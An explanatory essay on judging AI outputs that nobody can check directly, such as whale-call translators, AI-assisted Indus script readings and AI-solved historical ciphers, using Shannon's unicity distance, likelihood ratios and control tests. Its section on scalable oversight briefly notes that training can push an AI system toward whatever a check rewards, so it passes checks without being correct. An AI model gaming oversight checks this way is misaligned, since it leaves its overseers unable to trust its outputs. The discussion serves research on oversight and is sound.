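# Evaluating AI outputs where no human can check the ground truth

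## What it means that no one can check the answer

Evaluators usually test an AI system by comparing its output with a known correct answer, called the ground truth. For example, they can score a model that reads X-rays against readings that radiologists have agreed on. This method fails when nobody has a correct answer to compare with, as now happens in several fields. AI systems generate meanings for animal calls, readings of scripts that died out thousands of years ago, and explanations of diseases that doctors do not understand. People in these fields still have to decide what to believe, so they rely on indirect tests, some of them much older than AI. These tests vary widely in how many wrong answers they let through.

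Suppose an AI system turns a burst of sperm whale clicks into the English sentence "Follow me down, the squid are deep today." No existing system does this, though Project CETI, a nonprofit that studies sperm whales off Dominica, aims to translate their communication. Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025) asked in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* how anyone could tell whether a whale-to-English translator was working. They single out the danger of hallucination, a false translation that reads as fluently and plausibly as a true one.

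The ancient seal is a real case. In November 2026 Siva Raj, an independent data scientist, announced that he and a collaborator had used the AI assistant Claude to read nearly two-thirds of the inscriptions of the Indus civilisation, which flourished some 4,000 years ago in what is now Pakistan and north-west India. National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026) reports that, by his account, Tamil names fit the stone seals better than Sanskrit or Munda ones. The disease case is hypothetical. A system that has processed the medical literature outputs the hypothesis that an old blood-pressure drug slows scarring of the lungs by blocking an enzyme that no one had connected with scarring.

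### Why the answer is missing

The people who carved the Indus seals knew what the signs stood for, but that knowledge died with them. The surviving inscriptions are typically about five signs long, no bilingual text like the Rosetta Stone has been found, and scholars do not know what language the Indus people spoke. If an excavator found an Indus text beside a translation into a known script, scholars would have part of the ground truth. Until then, they have only a small number of short texts and cannot run experiments to test their readings.

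Sperm whales still use their clicks today, but researchers cannot ask them what the clicks mean, if they mean anything. The whales click in short patterns that biologists call codas. Maier (2026), in *Listening to the Deep*, counts roughly twenty-two types, two of which make up about two-thirds of all recordings, and notes that decades of fieldwork have not revealed what the patterns might mean. Whales cannot correct a mistranslation the way a villager can correct a visiting linguist. Researchers also lack parallel texts, the same passage in both languages, and *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022) examines whether anyone can even recognise a successful translation without them. Researchers can at least observe how whales respond to something they do, for instance playing back a recorded call, whereas an epigrapher studying an inscribed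 seal has no such test.

Nobody has yet observed whether the lung drug slows the scarring. A clinical trial could show this, but it would take several years and many patients. Similarly, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that anyone who wants to score a model's forecasts must wait for the events. They also describe a harder case from the courts. If a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend and a judge jails the defendant, no one can observe whether the defendant would have reoffended if released.

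Sometimes a correct answer exists, but people aren't good enough to judge it. Chess is the standard example. Leela Chess Zero, the engine that Fluri and colleagues studied, estimates the result of each position under perfect play by both sides, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). People can measure the engine's overall strength from its game results, but they can't check any single estimate, such as 0.3 for the position after move 23, because the best human judge is weaker than the engine.

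An answer can be too long for people to check, just as it can be too difficult. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. When an AI system produces a proof with more steps than anyone can read, mathematicians can have a computer check each step.

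How much a test has to show depends on why no one can check the answer. Researchers can eventually check the lung hypothesis in a trial, so an earlier test only has to show whether the trial is worth running. No similar check is planned for a reading of a seal, so anyone who accepts it will probably do so on indirect evidence alone.

### Whether a correct translation exists

Fluri and colleagues base their method on the assumption that the ground truth exists but is unknown. That assumption is safe for chess. It is a little less safe for the Indus seals, since one study has suggested that the signs were closer to coats of arms or makers' marks than to writing. It is openly disputed for animal calls.

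One long-standing view treats an animal call as a coded message. According to *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?*, the early ethologists, the first scientists to describe animal signals systematically in nature, saw signalling as a transfer of information. *Overcoming bias in the comparison of human language and animal communication* describes the resulting "code model", in which the caller encodes a message, the message crosses a noisy channel, and the listener decodes it. The paper criticises this model as too narrow. If calls do work this way, a translator has a definite target, the message the caller encoded.

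Functionalists deny that most calls have such a target. *A Functionalist Framework for Machine Learning in Animal Communication* argues that animal signals are largely non-referential, meaning that they do not stand for things as nouns do, and that they "function primarily to manipulate the behavior of others rather than exchange information". The biologist John Maynard Smith had already defined a signal without requiring it to be about anything, as "any act or structure which alters the behaviour of other organisms" (quoted in *Why language really is not a communication system*).

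If a call sends a troop of monkeys up the nearest tree, an English translator has to choose among "leopard", "climb" and "I am frightened", which all fit the scene. On the functionalist view, there may be no fact that settles the choice, because once a biologist has described who calls, in what circumstances, and what the listeners then do, there is no further message to recover.

The same paper has a warning for machine learning in particular. Language models learn much of what a word in human text means from the words around it, but the functionalists argue that animal signals have no self-contained semantics of this kind. If they are right, a model trained on every coda ever recorded, with no information about what the whales were doing at the time, would have no meaning to find, and any English it produced would be invented.

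Manipulation explains what the caller gains, but it explains less well why listeners keep responding. *Inferential Communication* describes the rival information model, in which a signal reduces the recipient's uncertainty and a recipient who interprets it properly benefits. Some calls do look like labels. *We're now close to cracking the secret language of animals* (Pilcher, 2026) describes the signature whistles that bottlenose dolphins use to broadcast their identity and call to one another, and the calls that elephants use to address particular members of their group. A functionalist can answer that such a call only has to get one individual's attention, and even the information model does not imply that each signal matches one meaning. The dispute remains unresolved, but a claim about what a call does to its listeners has a ground truth, even if a claim about its English equivalent turns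 out to have none.

Scientists who work with the animals have grown impatient with talk of decoding their communication. *Can AI really help us 'talk' to animals?* (bdnews24, September 2026) relays several of their warnings from The Guardian. Stephanie King, who co-leads a dolphin research project at the University of Bristol, said that presenting AI as a tool to "crack" animal language is misleading and risks pushing scientists towards premature claims. Joyce Poole, an authority on African savanna elephants, called the goal of talking to animals "kind of gimmicky". Luke Rendell, a marine mammal researcher at the University of St Andrews, said that the hype has outpaced the science and that some organisations treat decoding as a matter of "when", not "if".

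Rendell added that overreach of this sort had damaged the field before. The Conversation's *Are we really about to talk to whales?* describes how John Lilly promoted dolphins, on weak evidence, as an alien intelligence with a complex language. The resulting disrepute affected research on whales and dolphins for decades and kept the genuine discovery of signature whistles from getting much attention. Press coverage in November 2026 was divided. Pilcher wrote that science was "on the cusp" of decoding animal communication and conversing with animals, while Euronews' *Could artificial intelligence help us talk with animals one day?* (2026) called translation "a distant prospect". Euronews is closer to the truth, because finding a whistle that works as a name is a real discovery but still far from translating a sentence.

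### How far a passed check should move belief

A check is any procedure that gives evidence about a claim without access to the ground truth. Playing a call back to whales is a check, and so is asking whether a proposed reading gives the same sign the same value on every seal. Wrong claims sometimes pass. The false pass rate is the chance that a wrong claim passes a given check, and the likelihood ratio is how much more often a true claim passes than a false one does:

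likelihood ratio = (chance that a true claim passes) ÷ (chance that a false claim passes)

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the effect of a pass:

odds after the pass = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose each of 10,000 claims has a 1% chance of being true (odds of 1 to 99), and a true claim passes the check 95% of the time. On average, 100 of the claims are true, and 95 of those pass. The chance that a passing claim is true then depends on how many of the 9,900 false claims also pass.

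| False pass rate | Likelihood ratio | False claims that pass | Chance that a claim which passed is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.9 | 4,950 | about 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 9.5 | 990 | about 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 99 | about 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | about 10 | about 91% |

True claims pass the check equally often in every row of the table. If half of all wrong claims also pass, a pass raises confidence in a claim from 1% to about 2%, which gives a sensible person little reason to act differently. If only one wrong claim in a thousand passes, it raises confidence to about 91%. A researcher who reports only that a translation or decipherment passed its test has left out the most important number, the share of wrong claims that pass. Researchers can often estimate this share without the ground truth by running the check on claims that are certainly wrong and counting how many pass.

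The 1% starting probability is an assumption, but not an unfair one for a field like decipherment. *A cryptanalytic decipherment of the Indus script* (yajnadevam, 2024) dismisses all earlier attempts as "partial, unsatisfactory and unfalsifiable" and reads the inscriptions as grammatically correct Sanskrit. Raj reads them as Tamil. At most one can be right about the language, and each further incompatible reading lowers the share of such claims that can be true. Someone with good reason to start at 10% would end at about 17% after the weak check and about 99% after the strict one.

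A check that is nearly worthless for confirming claims can still be a decent way to reject them. A true claim fails only 5% of the time, so failing either check makes a claim much less likely to be true. The probability falls from 1% to about 0.1% with the weak check and to about 0.05% with the strict one.

Combining weak checks helps, but slowly. If the checks err independently, their likelihood ratios multiply, and a claim needs eight straight passes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.9, to become more likely true than false. A true claim has about a one in three chance of failing at least one of those eight checks. If all eight miss the same kinds of error, the later passes may add almost nothing.

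### Scalable oversight

People who supervise advanced AI face the same problem when they use scalable oversight, a set of methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people could not do or judge unaided. Developers train many systems partly by rewarding outputs that human raters approve of. A rater who cannot tell a sound answer from one that is only convincing rewards both, and this problem grows as systems become more capable than their raters. Fluri and colleagues say most earlier work tries to elicit answers that people can be confident are correct. They instead look for answers that people can show to be wrong, a more modest aim for which even a weak check is useful.

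Researchers can study oversight in the laboratory by setting problems whose answers they know and their human judges do not. They can then score an oversight method against the known answers and adjust it until its results match. Nobody can do this with whale codas or Indus seals. Some open questions are eventually answered, when a trial reports its results or someone deciphers a script, and researchers can then see which earlier checks had favored the correct answer.

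Researchers in these fields also have long experience of being fooled. Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, but he was responding to small involuntary movements by the person asking. His answers were right, so anyone who graded only the answers would have passed him. The episode has been a "warning label" in the study of animal minds ever since (Fondation Pierre du Bois, 2026). Trainers who taught sign language to apes repeatedly faced the suspicion that their animals were also responding to cues, and Irene Pepperberg designed her training of the parrot Alex in response to that suspicion.

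The comparison with AI oversight fails at one point, because training can push an AI system towards whatever a check rewards. An inscribed seal doesn't change in response to a scholar's test, and whales don't adapt their calls to get a translation accepted. With an AI system, the false pass rate that researchers measured beforehand may therefore be far lower than the rate among the outputs they actually receive.

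## How much data it takes to rule out wrong answers

Cryptographers can often work out the false pass rate for a secret message before anyone has solved it. A candidate key passes their check if it turns the message into readable language. On a short message, too many keys pass. Suppose someone encrypts a five-letter word by shifting each letter along the alphabet by its own secret amount, and the result is WNAIW. One set of shifts turns this into RIVER, another turns it into WATER, and every other five-letter word also has a set that produces it, so nobody can tell from the message alone which word the sender wrote. If the sender uses the same five shifts over and over to encrypt a whole page, only one set is likely to make the whole page readable.

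### Shannon's unicity distance

In a classified Bell Labs memorandum, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1945) asked how long an intercepted message must be to have a unique solution. He published the theory four years later in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, and cryptographers call the length he found the unicity distance.

The amount of data needed to rule out wrong answers depends on two quantities. The key entropy, H(K), measures the number of possible keys in bits. A cipher with 1,024 (2^10) equally likely keys has a key entropy of 10 bits. The redundancy, D, measures how predictable each letter is, also in bits. A letter drawn at random from 26 carries 4.7 bits of information, but a letter of ordinary English carries only about 1.5, because it can often be predicted from the letters before it, as a U can after a Q. English therefore has a redundancy of about 3.2 bits per letter.

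A wrong key usually turns the message into something like a random string. Of the 2^(4.7n) possible strings of n letters, only about 2^(1.5n) are sensible English, so a single wrong key has a false pass rate of about 2^(−nD). Multiplying this by the number of keys gives the number of wrong keys that will pass, on average:

false solutions ≈ 2^(H(K) − nD)

The number falls to one when n equals H(K) ÷ D, which is called the unicity distance. In a simple substitution cipher, the kind in newspaper puzzles, each letter of the alphabet stands for another throughout the message. There are about 4 × 10^26 ways to arrange the alphabet, so the key entropy is 88.4 bits and the unicity distance is 88.4 ÷ 3.2, or about 28 letters.

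| Letters of text | H(K) − nD | Wrong keys that give readable English |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56.4 | about 10^17 |
| 20 | 24.4 | about 22 million |
| 28 | −1.2 | about 0.4 |
| 40 | −39.6 | about one in a trillion |

With a ten-letter message, a wrong key has only about one chance in four billion of passing, but there are so many keys that about 10^17 wrong ones still pass. Many of these keys differ only in letters that the message doesn't contain, but they still produce about 4,500 distinct texts if the message's ten letters are all different.

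The number of letters required also depends on the estimate of D. If the estimate includes only patterns that span a few letters, D is nearer 2.3 bits and the requirement rises to about 38 letters.

### Applying the measure to an undeciphered script

Deciphering a script usually takes far more text than breaking a cipher, because the script's key is larger. Suppose an imaginary script uses 400 signs to write a known language with 60 syllables. Each sign stands for one syllable, and several signs may stand for the same one. Specifying each sign's value takes log2 60, or 5.9 bits, so the key entropy is about 2,360 bits. If the language has a redundancy of 1.5 bits per syllable, a unique solution takes about 1,600 signs of text. An inscription of five signs, the typical length on the Indus seals, would supply about 7.5 of the 2,360 bits.

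Even then, scholars would be unable to read some signs. A single occurrence of a sign gives about 1.5 bits of evidence, which narrows its 60 possible values to about 21, however well scholars know the neighbouring signs. The sign has to appear about four times before the evidence points to one value.

Not knowing which language a text is in adds little to the amount of text needed, provided that scholars know every candidate well enough to recognise a sensible sentence in it. A choice among 100 languages adds 6.6 bits to the key, which four or five more signs would cover. A lenient dictionary adds much more. If the decipherer accepts rare words, missing vowels and irregular grammar, more strings count as sensible and D falls, and halving D doubles the text required.

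The problem is even worse if a decipherer can choose among three values for a sign each time it appears. Each choice adds log2 3, or 1.58 bits, of freedom to the reading, but each new sign gives only 1.5 bits of evidence against wrong readings. The exponent in Shannon's formula becomes at least 2,360 + 0.08n, which grows with the corpus, so no amount of text gives a unique answer. WNAIW has no unique reading for the same reason, since the shift can be chosen separately for every letter.

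Some real scripts, such as Mesopotamian cuneiform, have signs with several values. A decipherer can allow for this by stating a rule that determines the value from context, because a rule adds to the key only once. Any calculation of the unicity distance therefore has to include the freedoms in a reading, and this applies to yajnadevam's Sanskrit reading of the Indus script, which uses that measure.

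### Ciphers solved with AI in 2026

Historical ciphers are a much easier case, since the solver usually knows the language, the key is short and anyone can see whether the result is readable. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

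One of the solved texts is an 1809 letter to Marshal Auguste de Marmont. Carter Church, an AI engineer, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra one prompt and one image, and had the solution six hours later. According to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, Church saw "essentially zero chance an incorrect key could produce coherent and historically consistent output". Shannon's arithmetic supports this claim for the letter as a whole, which has two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters, but it gives less assurance about any symbol that appears only once.

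Schneier (2026) relays an account, in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message*, of the same model breaking a message encrypted with Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. The model picked the message from a list of unbroken ones, guessed that it contained the place name Rosenow twice in a row, wrote its own search software and found the key. The standard three-rotor army machine had about 1.6 × 10^20 combinations of rotor order, rotor position and plug wiring. That is 67 bits, fewer than a newspaper puzzle has, so about 21 letters would be enough to single out the key. Enigma was hard to break because finding the key took so much work, which the unicity distance doesn't measure.

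Simple substitution ciphers are easier in both respects. Antal, Pavuk and colleagues (2026) showed that ChatGPT, using the older models GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, could solve selected examples from a set of encrypted historical postcards, most of them in such ciphers. A postcard with 100 letters has more than three times the text needed to rule out wrong solutions.

The same arithmetic helps with a disputed solution. In 1653 the Scottish royalist Sir Thomas Urquhart ended a book with two lines of 32 numbers each, which nobody was known to have deciphered. Jaff (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, reports that Anthropic's model found the rule in 44 minutes. The book contains 32 numbered petitions. The reader matches each number in a line to the petition in the same position, counts that many words into the petition and writes down the first letter of that word. The result is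 a rhyming couplet that begins "O God uphold King Charls the Second".

Sixty-four letters of English have about 205 bits of redundancy. If the model had tried a million rules of this kind, that would have offset 20 of those bits, and the chance that any wrong rule produced readable English would still be about 2^−185.

After Schneier (2026) reported the solution in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, one reader linked to a refutation and another quoted a report that the British Library's copy of the book lacks the cipher. On the Czech technology site Root.cz, kjfriedo writes in *AI zrejme rozlúštila 373 rokov starú šifru, otvorila však nový bibliografický problém* that a copy in the National Library of Scotland contains the full cipher, and that the rule reproduces all 64 letters from an 1834 edition. The differences between copies raise a question about how the book was printed, but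 any refutation of the reading would have to explain why the rule reproduces those 64 letters.

The model also proposed a solution to a longer Urquhart cipher, but it fits only if some deviations from its rule are allowed. Under the rule, each number points to a word on the corresponding page of another of Urquhart's books. Of the 275 letters that the model could read, 231 match the rule exactly and 44 are off by one to three words. Nine more letters make no sense, and from the 159th number onwards the pages are off by one. kjfriedo considers this solution less firmly verified for these reasons.

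It takes about 290 bits to specify which 44 letters are off, by how many words and in which direction, and where the pages slip. The 275 letters carry about 880 bits of redundancy, so this slack uses up about a third of the evidence. Seventeenth-century spelling weakens the remaining evidence, but D would have to fall by two-thirds before such a poem was likely to arise by chance. Individual letters among the 44 could still be wrong, and someone with a physical copy of the book could check them.

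Some messages are too short to solve from the ciphertext alone. A 1574 letter from Charles de Danzay, the French ambassador to Denmark, has a paragraph in cipher that may have been "too short to solve analytically", according to Tomokiyo's Cryptiana post *Reconstruction of a Cipher used by Charles de Danzay* (2026). Sergey Ryabov reconstructed the cipher only when he found a 1578 letter with the decipherment written in the margin.

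The solved ciphers are also not a fair sample of open problems. Jaff told the model to avoid ciphers that could support many plausible answers. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, the historian Breen (2026) lists several conditions that make a problem suitable for these models, most importantly that someone can clearly prove or disprove a solution. Tomokiyo told AFP (carried by The Straits Times) that some ciphers may stay unsolved for years because there is less relevant data to work with.

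### Translation without parallel texts

A cryptographer can recognise a correct solution because it reads like ordinary French or English, but a correct translation of whale codas might not read that way, since whales presumably don't talk about most of what English speakers write about. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues ask when this way of recognising a correct answer could still work.

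"A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication" defines the correct translation of a whale text as the one a hypothetical mermaid, fluent in both English and the whales' language, would give. Where English has no words for something, she uses phrases like "something about echolocation". A translator's error is the share of texts on which its output differs from hers.

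No one can consult the mermaid, so the method scores how plausible an English text would be as a translation. A language model can supply this score. GPT-3, for instance, assigned "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times the probability of the same sentence with "father". The method runs every candidate translator on the recorded texts and keeps the one whose outputs are most plausible overall.

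The theory assumes that the true translator is among the candidates, that different source texts always get different translations, and that somebody has already turned the recordings into text. It also assumes that the true translations score as plausible. If whales said things that seemed absurd in English, the method would reject the correct translator.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for two artificial languages. The "common nonsense" model has no grammar at all. The two languages share only the fact that some fraction α of texts would be nonsense in either, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". A translator that gets a share ε of the texts wrong will sooner or later output nonsense, and its chance of getting through m texts without doing so is about e^(−αεm). With |Θ| candidates to eliminate, bad ones are likely to survive only if ε is below about ln|Θ| ÷ (αm). The theorem says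 that, with 99% probability:

error = O( ln|Θ| ÷ (α × min(m, |T|)) )

Here |T| is the number of different texts in the source language, and O( ) omits a constant factor. The formula closely resembles Shannon's, with ln|Θ| in place of the key entropy and α in place of the redundancy.

If 1,000 bits are enough to describe any candidate translator, α is 0.1 and the hidden constant is 1, getting the error down to 10% takes about 69,000 texts, and the language must contain at least that many different texts. If the whales had only 5,000 different exchanges, the formula would give an error bound above 1, which guarantees nothing, and more recordings of the same exchanges wouldn't help.

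The "knowledge graph" model does have structure. Each language is a set of statements linking pairs of things, for example "sharks eat salmon". Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate it with three Welsh sentences. *Siarc* appears twice in one of them, and in the English sentences only sharks eat their own kind, so *siarc* probably means shark. *Eog* is the only other animal word that occurs alongside *siarc*, and this points to salmon. The error bound is:

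error ≤ O( log n ÷ (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n ÷ m) )

English can describe n things, and the source language can describe r of them. The average number of links per thing is d, and α now measures how far the two sets of links agree. The part of the bound that contains m shrinks with more recordings, but the other part does not. If two fish eat the same prey and have the same predators, no amount of text is enough to tell them apart in this model. Such ties are rarer when each thing has more links, which is why a complex language is easier to translate than a simple one. Agreement between the links matters even more, since halving α quadruples the part of the error that extra data cannot remove.

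Structure also reduces the number of candidates. In one of the simulations, the source language describes nine things and English describes ten. There are about 3.6 million possible translators if each sentence's meaning comes from the meanings of its words, compared with about 10^162 if each sentence could mean anything.

The simulations agree with the theorems, but they use languages generated from the same two models, so they can't show that whale communication resembles either model. Biologists would have to know how complex codas are and how much common ground whales have with English speakers, and they don't have good estimates of either.

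### Low loss and correct translation

Paradise and colleagues prove a theorem that doesn't need the true translator to be among the candidates. It uses a loss, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how unlikely a translation is given whatever else researchers observed at the time, such as the whales' location or the water temperature. They choose the translator with the lowest average loss on m recordings. With probability at least 1 − δ, its average loss on new recordings exceeds that of the best candidate by no more than:

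√( 2 ln(|F| ÷ δ) ÷ m )

where |F| is the number of candidates. For translators that take 1,000 bits to describe, and a δ of 1%, 100,000 recordings bring the gap below 0.12 and about 560,000 bring it below 0.05. A practical translator is far larger. Goldwasser and colleagues mention one with 5 billion parameters, and even at one bit per parameter, a gap of 0.05 would take about 2.8 trillion recordings. Paradise and colleagues go on to use the theorem to compare the cost of observing animals with that of experimenting on them.

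The theorem limits a loss that researchers can calculate, but a translator can have a low loss and still be completely wrong. Suppose the loss penalises only translations that mention feeding when the whales' tags show no feeding. A translator that turns every coda into "The water is calm" translates nothing, but it never mentions feeding, so it has the lowest possible loss, zero, and satisfies the bound.

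A more demanding loss excludes more wrong translators. Paradise and colleagues propose a shuffle test, which checks whether translated turns make more sense in their original order, and it would exclude this wrong translator. The guarantee still applies only to the loss. The 2023 theorems limit the distance from the truth, but only under substantial assumptions about how the true translations relate to plausible English.

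### Quine and the limits of data

The mermaid's translation can serve as the standard only if there is a single correct translation, apart from differences in wording. The philosopher W. V. Quine denied this even for human languages. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist among people whose language is unrelated to any known one. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached parts of a rabbit, so the linguist cannot tell by pointing which of the two the word means.

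The linguist could point to an ear and then a foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. This test works only if the linguist already knows which local expression means "the same". Someone who prefers "rabbit part" can translate that expression as "belongs to the same animal as", and every answer will still fit. Quine concluded that two translation manuals could each fit everything the speakers would ever be disposed to say and still conflict, and that no fact would make one of them right. He later accepted that the rabbit example concerns only what single words refer to and does not establish his stronger claim, that translations of whole sentences could also conflict.

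Noam Chomsky replied in 1968 that any evidence fits more than one theory throughout science, including physics, and nobody infers from this that there are no physical facts. Quine answered that more than one translation would still fit even after every physical fact was settled. That answer persuades only people who already agree that physical facts, including facts about behaviour, determine everything there is to know about meaning.

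John Searle objected in 1987 that speakers know from their own case that they mean rabbits and not rabbit parts. If he is right, there is a correct translation, but an outsider still has no way to know which it is. David Lewis argued that facts about the world help settle the translation. On his view, words refer to natural kinds of thing unless their use rules this out, and a rabbit is a more natural candidate than a rabbit part.

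Gareth Evans's reply (1975) is the most useful to someone collecting data, because it uses evidence about how words combine. Speakers who see a brown rabbit with one white foot should agree to "white gavagai" if "gavagai" means "rabbit part", since a white rabbit part is in view. If they refuse, "rabbit" explains their behaviour better. A defender of "rabbit part" can retranslate "white" as "part of a white animal", but such changes require others and make the dictionary longer. The formulas with ln|Θ| support a preference for simple translators, which would count against this defence.

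Data can distinguish between two possible meanings of an animal call whenever the difference affects when the call occurs or how listeners respond. For example, data can show whether a monkey's alarm call refers to leopards or eagles. Evans's test could distinguish "leopard" from "leopard part" only if the monkeys combined their calls in a suitable way.

No amount of data can settle some other differences between translations. A perverse translator could take every name to refer to the whole universe minus the thing named, and adjust every verb to match, so that "runs" becomes "is everything except something that runs". Each sentence would be true in the same circumstances as before, so more text would never be evidence for one translation manual over the other. Two people who used different manuals could both be fluent in both languages, and each would count the other's translations as errors.

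The problem hardly affects ciphers, because Urquhart either enciphered a given letter or did not. It also doesn't affect the sound values of a script, since the syllable an Indus carver attached to a sign is a historical fact, whatever the word meant. If two translations from a whale translator lead to the same expectations about what whales do, an evaluator can accept either, because no recording or experiment could favour one over the other.

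## Testing whether the method would also confirm a wrong answer

Decipherers make many choices without recording them, such as which dictionary to use and which odd spellings to accept, so anyone who applies Shannon's formula to a reading will probably count too few of these choices. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a control, in which they put a wrong answer through the same method and see whether it also passes.

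### How a control works

Suppose a method has picked Tamil as the language of a set of seals. A control then takes four steps:

1. Fix the method, including the dictionary, the scoring rule and every permitted exception.
2. Replace Tamil with a rival language, such as Japanese, or replace the seals with texts that certainly contain no Tamil.
3. Rerun the whole method, including any search for the best solution.
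4. Compare the scores.

If wrong answers score about as well as the favoured one, the score is no evidence for it. If they all do much worse, the researcher can work out how high the false pass rate might still be. When the rate is f, the chance that n wrong answers all fail is (1 − f)^n. Setting this chance to 5%, a common statistical cut-off, gives an upper limit:

highest plausible f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

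The limit is 78% with two failed rivals, 35% with seven, and 0.3% with a thousand. The formula relies on the controls being a fair sample of the wrong answers that might fool the researcher, and often they are not.

For example, in *How Non-Linguistic Is the Indus Sign System?*, Nair (2026) shuffled the signs within each Indus inscription 1,000 times and measured conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about the next sign once the current one is known. The real inscriptions had an entropy of 3.23 bits, about 90 standard deviations below the shuffled average of 4.61, so chance cannot explain the order of the signs. But emblems and tax receipts also follow an order, so the result doesn't show whether the signs encode speech, as Nair acknowledges.

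The third step matters because a search will find a best answer even in noise. Zenil and Uthamacumaran (2026), in *Reconstruction of Geometric and Structural Aspects of Undeciphered Messages by Information-theoretic Methods*, tried their method on the Arecibo message, a picture that astronomers broadcast by radio in 1974. The message consists of 1,679 bits, which the receiver should arrange in rows of 23. Zenil and Uthamacumaran tried every row width from 10 to 100 and scored how simple each resulting picture was. The raw score was best at a width of 11, partly because the score depends on the shape of the grid. They then shuffled the bits, scored the shuffled versions at each width, and found that the real message beat its own shuffles by the most at a width of 23. To allow for having tried 91 widths, they repeated the full scan on 199 shuffled messages, and no width stood out as much in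 any of them.

Rival answers also need equal effort. If someone spends a year improving a Tamil reading of the seals and an afternoon on a Japanese one, the Tamil reading will probably look better, whatever language the seals are in.

| Control | What stays the same | What a clear win over the control rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Signs scrambled within each text | The signs in each text and its length | That the order of the signs is random |
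| Random values for the signs | The texts and the dictionary | That any set of values would do |
| A rival language, given equal effort | The texts, the search and the scoring | That the method works equally well for that language |
| Invented seals with meanings but no sounds | Much of the order and frequency of the signs | That such a system would score as well as the real seals |

### The Tamil reading of November 2026

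Siva Raj first asked Claude to decipher the Indus script, and Claude replied that this was impossible without a Rosetta Stone. Raj told National Geographic that he then asked how scholars had deciphered Linear B, a script from the Bronze Age Aegean, without one. He modelled his approach on theirs, working out the structure of the inscriptions before trying to identify the language.

Raj and his collaborator assume that most signs stand for whole words and that many seals carry names and titles. They argue that each seal has an opener, a middle, a count and a closer. Claude judged what the signs depict, such as a fish, and translated the words for those things into Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda. It then checked which language's proper names best fit the seals. As a control, they scrambled the signs and tested each language again. They reasoned that if the scrambled seals were unreadable, the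 pattern was probably real. Raj reports that Tamil did best.

The scrambled control is weak here because scrambling spoils any reading that depends on the order of opener, middle, count and closer, whatever the language. A reading in the wrong language would therefore probably also do better on the real seals than on the scrambled ones.

Sanskrit and Munda are more useful controls, but with only two of them, the false pass rate could still be as high as 78%. One of the three languages also had to come first. If Tamil had a one in three chance of winning by luck and was certain to win if it was the right language, its win has a likelihood ratio of only 3, which would raise the probability of a claim from 1% to about 3%. A very large margin would be stronger evidence if the three languages had comparable lists of names.

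The preprint also claims to have deciphered 150 signs that make up 86% of the legible sign occurrences. This figure mostly reflects how often the common signs occur, and anyone who assigned values to the same 150 signs at random would also cover 86%. Asko Parpola, who favours an early Dravidian language (the family that includes Tamil), claims far less. In *Most recent iteration of the same claim*, he explains that he has proposed interpretations for some two dozen signs and does not think a complete decipherment is possible with the material now available.

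Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, asked whether someone could game Raj's system by choosing "picture-friendly" names. In English, a list with Fisher and Archer would match seals with a fish or a bow, while a list of Johnsons and Williamses would match very little. Garlapati ran Japanese through the same code and found that it could also "read" the same seal. He concluded that "the Indus script has not been cracked". Others said that Raj's code had also failed in their own tests.

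Hardly anyone would suggest that the Indus people spoke Japanese, so Garlapati's result is an example of the method confirming a wrong answer. It shows that a plausible reading of a seal is poor evidence for a language. It does not show that Japanese fits the seals as well as Tamil does, which would require scoring both languages on all the seals. If Tamil scored highest among 50 languages with equally long lists of names, luck would be a poor explanation. Tamil might still score highest because more of its names come from things that are easy to draw. Running the code on invented seals could test this. If Tamil scored highest there too, its lead would have nothing to do with the Indus script.

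### The Sanskrit reading of 2024

Scroll.in counts more than a hundred such decipherments published since 1925, when the first one proposed Sumerian, and none has persuaded more than its proposer and a few others. Farmer (2025), in *Most recent iteration of the same claim*, quotes an explanation that he and two colleagues gave in 2004. They argued that scripts of the third millennium BCE left out so much of the spoken language, and used signs in so many ways, that a decipherer who invents enough rules can produce a half-convincing reading in any language. Hrozný, the chief decipherer of Hittite, was among those who fooled themselves this way. Farmer and his colleagues add that claimants usually publish only samples, which makes the number of rules look reasonable.

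The Sanskrit proposal by yajnadevam avoids that last fault, since he claims to read every inscription and translates more than 500. He uses repeated signs to narrow down the possible words. In his English example, a three-sign word in which only the first two signs match can only be EEL, while a word with three different signs could be any of about 556. A sign that appears in several inscriptions needs a value that works in all of them, so he lists the possible values for each inscription and keeps those that appear in every list.

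Prekshaa's *The Yajnadevam Paper on the Sindhu-Sarasvati Valley Script* points out that yajnadevam's method assumes the seals are in Sanskrit. Sanskrit readings are therefore evidence for that assumption only if the same method fails with other languages or other texts. yajnadevam instead relies on having read more text than the unicity distance. On his website, as quoted in Ugrashravas's *Pāṇini Protocol*, he writes that this is all that matters, even if the sign values "were derived in a dream".

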